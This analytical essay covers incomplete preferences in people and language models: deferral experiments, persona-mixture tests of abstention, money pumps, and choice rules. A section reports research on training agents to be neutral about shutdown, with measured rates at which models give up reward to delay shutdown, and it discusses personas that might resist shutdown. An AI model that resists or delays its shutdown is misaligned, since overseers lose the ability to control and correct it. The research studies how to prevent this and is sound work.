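*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) studied how forcing a choice affects people. Participants at the University of St Andrews saw 50 menus of two to four options, drawn from a set of six. Each option was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total, and participants could select more than one option. One group of 141 had to select at least one option from every menu, while another group of 141 could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

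At the end, each participant received an option from one randomly drawn menu, plus cash: £2.40 if they kept to their earlier selection, £1.20 if they switched to something they had not selected, and £2.10 if they had deferred and chose only then. Deferring therefore cost 30 pence. An indifferent participant had no reason to pay this, since they could select everything on the menu and get the full £2.40.

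About half of the people who were free to defer did so at least once. The group deferred on 12% of menus with two options, 7% with three and 4% with four. A fixed habit of deferring would give the same rate at every menu size. The falling rate fits people who have a clear favorite but can't rank the other options, and who defer unless one option beats all the rest. Such a person defers only on menus that lack the favorite, which are 10 of the 15 pairs, 10 of the 20 menus of three and 5 of the 15 menus of four. Decisions to defer also took longer on larger menus, about 13 seconds with four options and 6 with two, so people probably looked at the options before deferring.

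People who had to choose were less consistent than people who could defer. A complete ranking, possibly with ties, explained every choice for 4% of the first group and 13% of the second. Leaving out difficult choices can only improve this measure, but the difference remained when Gerasimou allowed for this by simulating random choices from the menus on which each person had chosen. Of the 17 perfectly consistent people who could defer, 14 did so at least once. The two groups took part on different dates, which may explain part of the difference.

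*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports a related experiment in which, for most people who deferred, incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than complete preferences did. The evidence for incomplete preferences is weaker when people give mixed answers instead of deferring. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations of such mixing. Stochastic choice accounted for most of it, and incomplete preferences for only a small part.

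### Does abstention track disagreement?

A researcher can let a language model defer by including that option among the answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with two possible actions, and let them answer "Equal" if both actions were equally valid or "Depends" if they couldn't decide. The study excludes these two answers from its ranking of the models' preferences and reports their frequency separately. "Equal" corresponds loosely to a tie and "Depends" to a gap, although a model might also answer "Depends" because the dilemma omits a fact it needs.

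A model may abstain because one of its personas ranks declining first, so an abstention doesn't necessarily show a gap in the model's preferences. If a third persona with a weight of 0.2 declines every moral question, the model abstains in 20% of runs whatever the other two prefer, even though each run has a complete ranking.

We can separate this habit from a response to disagreement by measuring the disagreement independently. The researcher would first offer each pair with no way to decline and record how often the more popular option wins, then offer the same pairs with a way to decline. The 2020 paper on deferral uses human data with this design, in which people chose between the films in 100 pairs both with and without the option to defer. The table shows how often a model would decline under four mechanisms.

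| Share of the more popular option when the model must choose | Answers only if two draws agree | Answers only if ten draws agree | Answers only if all personas agree | One persona with weight 0.2 always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% | 100% | 20% |
| 60% | 48% | 99.4% | 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 32% | 89% | 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

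A match with one of the middle columns would not be enough, since forced choices also split when a single noisy ranking has two options nearly tied. Sweetening one option helps distinguish a near tie from a disagreement between personas. If the clinic and the school are nearly tied, adding a bonus to the clinic should raise its share of the forced choices and make the model decline less often. If two personas firmly disagree, the bonus should have little effect on either rate.

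Post-training may also teach the Assistant to stay out of political controversies, which are the questions on which personas are most likely to disagree. Abstention would then rise with disagreement even if only the Assistant ever answered. The researcher could avoid this by staying within one subject and comparing pairs on which the personas agree, such as A⁺ and A, with pairs on which they don't, such as A and B. The researcher could use persona prompts beforehand to find out on which pairs the personas agree.

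It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on a language model. Hosseini et al. and Li et al. studied a different question, whether models decline or ask when the prompt leaves other people's preferences open. Even a positive result would leave some doubt about the mechanism, because blending the personas' scores can also make a model decline more often when the personas disagree.

### Training agents to choose at random

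Some AI safety researchers want to create preferential gaps on purpose, because they fear that a capable AI agent with the wrong goals would resist shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent would care about what it achieved before any given shutdown time, but would have no preference about when the shutdown came. Thornley proves that this, together with other conditions, makes an agent neutral, meaning roughly that it never gives up something it values to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

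*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers x to y if it always chooses x over y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses at random between them. For a mixture of personas, this definition gives exactly the unanimity relation. It also means developers can train an agent to lack a preference between short and long trajectories by training it to choose randomly between them.

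In a typical task, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays the shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. It repeats the task many times without being able to remember the lengths it chose before. On attempt i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier attempts with the same trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m gives the best short trajectory and the best long one the same basic reward. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that repeats its first length on the second attempt gets a reward of 0.95, and one that switches gets 1.05. Without memory of earlier attempts, the agent can't alternate deliberately, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

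A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the longer trajectory with an average probability of 0.995, and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.789. Training brought these figures to 0.487 and 0.502. Both models still almost always chose the better of two trajectories of the same length.

Choosing at random lowers performance, and the researchers disagree about how much. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to this problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Cullen and colleagues' language models get full marks for usefulness, but the measure compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. In the coin task, an agent that picks each length half the time still gets full marks, even though it collects 3 on average instead of 4.

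A defender of the mixture can accept all the choice data and still deny that the model lacks a preference. Suppose half the runs draw a persona that wants to keep going and half draw one that wants to stop, and both like valuable coins. The model would choose each length half the time, but every choice would express the strict preference of the persona drawn. Cullen and colleagues score neutrality by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which for two lengths is 0 if the model always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each equally often. The charity's 60/40 split scores 0.97 on this measure, although both personas care a great deal about the outcome. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, an earlier paper on the method, infers a missing preference from random choice only "given our behavioral notion of preference".

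The two accounts make different predictions when an agent can give up points to make a late shutdown more likely. Suppose an early and a late shutdown are equally likely, and the agent scores 2 if it stops early and 10 if it stops late. By giving up one point in either case, it can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%. This increases its expected score from 6 to 8.2 but lowers its score for each shutdown time, so a neutral agent would refuse. In the mixture, the persona that prefers to keep running would accept and the other would not, so the model would accept in half of its runs.

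Cullen and colleagues tested the models on 500 prompts with this structure that they had not used in training. Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most probable answer on more than half of the prompts for each model, and afterwards it almost never was. These results count against an even split between the two personas, but the probabilities are still well above zero, which is what neutrality would require.

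The training may also have taught Llama simply to avoid delaying shutdown, rather than to be neutral about it. Llama became reluctant to delay even in a control test where delaying gave a better score for every shutdown time. For Qwen, the remaining 0.30 could mean that 30% of runs draw a persona that wants to avoid shutdown, or that every run has the same weak tendency to give up score to delay it. The first possibility is probably more dangerous, because such a persona could keep resisting throughout the run.

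## What happens over a sequence of choices?

Suppose the charity's model already has the clinic grant with the bonus, A⁺. A donor offers to swap it for the school grant, B. If the model accepts, the donor offers to swap the school grant for the clinic grant without the bonus, A. A model that makes both swaps ends up with the clinic grant again but has lost the bonus, and both personas rank A below A⁺.

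In a random utility mixture that draws a new persona for each offer, this happens 24% of the time, because persona 2 (weight 0.4) has to make the first swap and persona 1 (weight 0.6) the second, and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The model keeps A⁺ 60% of the time and ends with B the other 16%. If the same persona answers both offers, the loss never happens, because persona 1 refuses the school and persona 2 accepts it and keeps it.

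Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. Ruth Chang suggested one of this form in 1997, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses sequences of trades to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem of choices that each seem to serve the chooser's concerns but together do not.

Rare personas make the loss less frequent but don't prevent it. With weights of 0.96 and 0.04, the model makes both swaps about 4% of the time. But a donor who can repeat each offer until the model accepts needs only 26 offers on average, or about four with the original weights. The donor can then start again with slightly smaller grants.

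A single conversation gives some protection, because the first swap stays in the context as evidence that persona 2 is speaking. If each persona picks the grant it likes less 10% of the time, the model makes both swaps in 9% of conversations, compared with 24% when it draws a new persona for every offer. A prompt that contains only "you have the school grant" lacks this evidence. An AI agent that works across many separate sessions, with a short note of the current state, may also lack it.

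It is harder to say who has lost. Persona 2 wanted the school and got it, and persona 1 then replaced the school with something it liked better. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler 2004) criticizes economists who let a person's preferences change with what the person owns, because this treats one person as several, and nobody can then judge whether the person's decisions leave them better or worse off. A mixture that draws a new persona for each offer has the same problem. We can call the result a loss only because both personas agree that A is worse than A⁺, which means that A⁺ ranks above A in the unanimity relation.

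### Keeping the default and picking at random

A unanimity chooser never makes the first swap if it keeps its default, as the one in *Why Subagents?* (the essay behind the pizza committee) does. Mandler uses incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to keep what they have, without assuming that their preferences change.

This caution leads to a worse result if the donor reverses the order. Suppose the model starts with the plain clinic grant, A, and can swap it for the school and then the school for A⁺. A chooser that keeps its default refuses the first swap and stays with A, although accepting both swaps would have added the bonus.

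A unanimity chooser that picks arbitrarily when it has no preference, and forgets its earlier choices, can lose the bonus just as the mixture does. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it goes from A⁺ to A in 25% of cases. It does worse if it always picks the first option in the prompt and the donor always names the new grant first, because it then makes both swaps every time. A fixed ranking of the grants, such as one by administrative cost, would prevent the move from A⁺ to A if it put A⁺ above A.

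### Remembering what one turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes that choosers with preferential gaps follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. A chooser that has given up A⁺ for B must then refuse to swap B for A, which would leave it with something worse than A⁺. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between A and B.

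Thornley shows that the rule never requires a choice against the chooser's preferences, given three assumptions:

- Strict preferences are transitive.
- The chooser knows in advance which trades it will be able to make.
- It can work backward from its later choices to its earlier ones.

Suppose the chooser has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because X ≻ Y, which is a problem only if the chooser also prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it prefers X to Z too, so it would have kept X if it had foreseen the choice between Y and Z. Without foresight, it can end up having to take Z, but Thornley attributes the resulting loss to missing knowledge rather than to the preferences.

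The rule is harder to apply in a mixture with fresh draws. If persona 1 is answering when the model holds the school grant, it strictly prefers the clinic, so following the rule means overriding its preference. On the unanimity reading, the model uses memory only to settle choices on which the personas disagree.

Critics object that money pump arguments assume a chooser who doesn't remember earlier trades. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that anyone who looked at the whole series of trades could avoid the loss. The assumption of no memory can be true of a language model that gets each offer in a fresh run.

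People may follow something like Thornley's rule. The psychology paper *Choices without preferences* (2025) gives a rational account of arbitrary choice under incomplete preferences. It covers the habit of keeping the status quo and "coherent arbitrariness", in which a person's first valuation is arbitrary but later ones are consistent with it.

Memory makes the two readings harder to tell apart in the original sequence. A unanimity chooser that accepts B 40% of the time and then refuses A ends with A⁺ in 60% of cases and B in 40%, as does a mixture whose persona lasts through both offers. A researcher could tell the two apart by sometimes offering A⁺ back instead of A. The table assumes that the unanimity chooser picks either option with equal probability wherever the rule allows both.

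| After the model has swapped A⁺ for B | Accepts A for B | Accepts A⁺ for B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, new persona for each offer | 60% | 60% |
| Mixture, same persona throughout | 0% | 0% |
| Unanimity with Thornley's rule | 0% | 50% |

Persona 2 has no reason to return to the clinic, with or without the bonus. The unanimity chooser may return to A⁺, because A⁺ is no worse than what it turned down. A chooser with a single noisy ranking might also refuse A but sometimes accept A⁺, if the bonus makes a large difference. The researcher should therefore check that the bonus has little effect on a first choice between the clinic and the school.

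### Planning the whole sequence

Thornley's memory rule doesn't by itself solve the reversed sequence, in which the model starts with A. If the model keeps A at the first offer, it hasn't yet turned down anything better, so it needs foresight to avoid that mistake.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule that avoids both kinds of loss. At each step, the chooser considers the plans still open to it that are acceptable by its preferences, and picks any that was not worse than another available plan at an earlier step. In the first sequence, the plans end in A⁺, B or A. The plan that ends in A is worse than keeping A⁺, so the chooser rules it out at the start and doesn't return to it after moving to B. In the reversed sequence, the chooser rules out keeping A because it can reach A⁺.

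Petersen proves that a chooser following this rule neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains. The preferences must be free of cycles that include a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity, and the unanimity relation meets it. The proof covers choosers who make a new plan at every step, choosers who work backward from the end, and choosers who make one plan and stick to it. It also covers chance events, but for choosers who replan at every step, the probability of an event can't depend on what they plan to do after it. *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, the journal version, characterizes the most permissive choice rule of this kind for transitive preferences.

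Some of the proofs assume that preferences stay the same from one step to the next. The unanimity relation meets this assumption as long as the same personas remain possible. A mixture that draws a new persona for each offer violates it, because the ranking behind each choice depends on which persona is drawn.

| Chooser | Starts with A⁺, offers B then A: ends with A | Starts with A, offers B then A⁺: ends with A |
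|---|---|---|
| Mixture, new persona for each offer | 24% | 60% |
| Mixture, same persona, considers one offer at a time | 0% | 60% |
| Mixture, same persona, plans ahead | 0% | 0% |
| Unanimity, keeps the default | 0% | 100% |
| Unanimity, coin toss, no memory | 25% | 50% |
| Unanimity, coin toss, Thornley's memory rule only | 0% | 50% |
| Unanimity, coin toss between acceptable plans | 0% | 0% |

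The figures vary as much within each reading as between readings, so a developer who knew which reading is right still could not tell whether a model wastes the bonus. Memory and the rule for gaps matter at least as much as the reading.

Planning doesn't help the mixture in the first row. Suppose persona 1 holds A and knows that accepting the school could lead to A⁺. If it accepts, there is a 40% chance that persona 2 answers the next offer and keeps the school. Accepting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10.1 = 6.06 to persona 1 on average, while keeping A is worth 10, so persona 1 refuses. It would accept only if it expected to answer the next offer as well.

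### John and David sign a contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell make a different case against gaps. They argue that committee members with vetoes would gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of those vetoes. Their example uses these utilities.

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
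| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David have one pizza and get a few random offers to swap it for another. They accept only if both prefer the new one. Both rank pepperoni above mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, John could promise not to veto the first swap if David promises not to veto the second. The pair would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that on 20% of evenings they have mushroom and the only offer is anchovy, and on 60% they have anchovy and the only offer is pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses anchovy three times as often as he gains it.

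Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one third. The pair then gains anchovy on 20% of evenings and loses it on 20%.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average gain | David's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give up their vetoes | −20 points | −40 points | +60 points | +1.0 | −0.2 |
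| David does so with probability 1/3 | −20 points | no change | +20 points | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The only change is that mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, which both men want. The same method works whenever a committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. The frequency of the third option rises smoothly with one probability and falls smoothly with the other, so some pair of probabilities leaves it unchanged. This is the pattern in the sweetening test, so a contract is possible wherever the test reveals a gap, provided the relevant offers can arise. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable and tend to become complete.

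### A committee that looks like a mixture

The random draw happens once, when John and David sign the contract. In a third of cases, they then follow the complete ranking above. In the other two thirds, David keeps his veto and the only missing preference is between pepperoni and anchovy. Every other pizza now compares the same way with both, so this missing preference now counts as a tie by Mandler's definition. An observer who watched many pairs of people with this contract would see each pair keep to one ranking, apart from that tie, and the rankings vary between pairs. A random utility mixture with one draw per run produces the same pattern.

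But the members don't hold the rankings in this mixture. John ranks mushroom above anchovy and David ranks anchovy above pepperoni, so neither man holds the ranking that puts anchovy between the other two. If a language model's personas had made such a bargain, a researcher who fitted rankings to the model's choices could recover the terms of the bargain and mistake them for a persona's preferences.

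The charity's personas could make a contract of the same form. Persona 1 would stop vetoing swaps from A to B, and persona 2 would stop vetoing swaps from B to A⁺. Where both promises held, the ranking would be A⁺ ≻ B ≻ A, so adding the small bonus would move the clinic from below the school to above it, which never happens with the original personas. The sweetening test could therefore reveal this kind of contract.

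### Is the contract necessary?

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps in the argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. This fits best if a designer, evolution or a training process sets their preferences beforehand. They also need similar beliefs about which offers will come, since otherwise there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. If they can trade strategically, the value of a pizza changes as time runs out, and they may need to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

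In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument covers only one way of handling gaps, a veto by members who look no further than the current offer. Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, excludes a whole sequence of trades if another is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one, and lets the chooser pick arbitrarily among the rest. If the pair has mushroom and knows that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it no longer stays with mushroom, and a contract would add nothing. If it doesn't know this, it can't see what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer of short-sighted agents could still have a reason to complete their preferences.

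Wentworth answers that real choosers rarely know which offers are coming, even if they think ahead. Thornley would treat an uncertain swap as a lottery. Suppose the model holds A and can take B, with a 50% chance of then being able to swap B for A⁺. If it would always make that second swap, taking B is worth 5.05 to each persona. Keeping A is worth 10 to persona 1 and nothing to persona 2, so persona 1 prefers keeping A and persona 2 prefers taking B. Neither choice is therefore a mistake under the unanimity relation.

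Some readers of the exchange feel that keeping A is still a mistake, because the other choice would have brought A⁺, which is clearly better, in one outcome and B, which is not clearly worse, in the other. Thornley objects that this standard ranks options in a circle. By the standard, a sure A beats a coin toss between A⁻ and B⁺, where a minus sign marks a slightly worse version of a grant. That toss beats a sure B, which beats a toss between A⁺ and B⁻, which beats a sure A. Thornley is right, since a standard that ranks options in a circle can't guide a choice among them.

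Petersen's proof supports the same reply. The chooser has no reason to bind itself with a contract if no other sequence of choices would leave it better off by its own preferences. Petersen accepts that collusion between subagents is a major obstacle to building an agent with gaps out of them, though an agent can have gaps without having subagents.

Planning might complete the preferences anyway. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that it doesn't when the chooser knows its possible future choices. They compare the chooser to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have gone to the water. If offers come as a surprise, the rule sometimes closes a gap. A model that gave up A⁺ for B and is then unexpectedly offered A must keep B.

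Petersen proves a limit on this when there are no chance events. If the options fall into classes so that the chooser can compare options within a class but not across classes, at least as many options as there are classes always stay open. For the charity, the classes are {A⁺, A}, {B} and {C}, so the choice between A⁺, B and C remains arbitrary however many surprises there are.

Wentworth objects that a chooser that picks a plan at the start and follows it acts from then on as if it had a complete ranking. He thinks the rule only moves all the completion of the chooser's preferences to the first moment. Petersen replies that a chooser who picks B over A⁺ today may pick A⁺ from the same menu tomorrow, so the first choice doesn't reveal a preference.

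The disagreement between Wentworth and Petersen resembles the one between the two readings of a language model. Wentworth describes a run after its plan is fixed, when it looks like a persona drawn from a mixture, while Petersen describes the chooser before that, when several plans are still acceptable. Wentworth's question is more urgent for AI safety because an agent that has settled on a plan could resist shutdown to carry it out. Petersen accepts that the planning rule alone doesn't prevent this, and relies on further conditions from an earlier version of Thornley's shutdown proposal.

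### Could personas keep an agreement?

The contract argument assumes that all members are present, can exchange promises and can't break them later. A language model that samples one persona per run may meet none of these conditions. Its personas have no vetoes to give up, and a promise made in one run doesn't bind the persona sampled in the next.

In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) interprets sticking to a plan as cooperation between a decision maker's successive selves. In a mixture with fresh draws, these selves have different rankings. Without an agreement, the original sequence ends with A⁺ 60% of the time, B (the school) 16% and A 24%. The personas could agree to keep the school's share at 16% and replace every A with A⁺. Under this agreement, persona 2 would accept the school only 40% of the time when it answered the first offer, and neither persona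 would later swap the school for A.

| Outcome of the original sequence | A⁺ | B | A | Average for persona 1 | Average for persona 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 60% | 16% | 24% | 8.46 | 1.66 |
| Agreement, if both keep it | 84% | 16% | 0% | 8.484 | 1.684 |

Each persona gains 0.024 on average from the agreement. But when persona 1 answers the second offer and the model holds the school, persona 1 can break the agreement and get the clinic, which is worth 10 more to it than the school. A larger bonus would make cooperation more valuable, but persona 1 would still gain by breaking the agreement in this case, and random sampling gives it no reason not to.

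A developer could put the agreement in every prompt, and a persona that likes to keep its word might follow it. The model would then be acting partly on a preference for keeping agreements, which neither charity persona has in the example. The written agreement would also have to describe a random policy, and a persona that could choose when to apply that policy might do so in its own favor.

Training could replace the bargain altogether, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest when they mention a designer or training process that optimizes short-sighted agents. If developers reward a model for the final result of a long series of choices, they penalize sequences that end with A when A⁺ was available. The model could avoid the penalty equally well by keeping one persona throughout, remembering what it turned down, or adopting a single ranking. Rewarding isolated answers creates no such pressure,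 because each swap looks reasonable by itself to someone who shares the values of the persona that made it.

Developers could also keep the memory outside the model. A program could list the grants that the model has given up and block any swap for a grant that every persona ranks below one on the list. The program would need only the unanimity relation, which researchers could estimate by prompting the model as each persona separately. With fresh draws, the model would end with A⁺ 60% of the time and B 40%. The program prevents the waste but isn't neutral between the personas. Persona 2's average rises from 1.66 to 4.06, while persona 1's falls from 8.46 to 6.06 because persona 1 can no longer undo the first swap.
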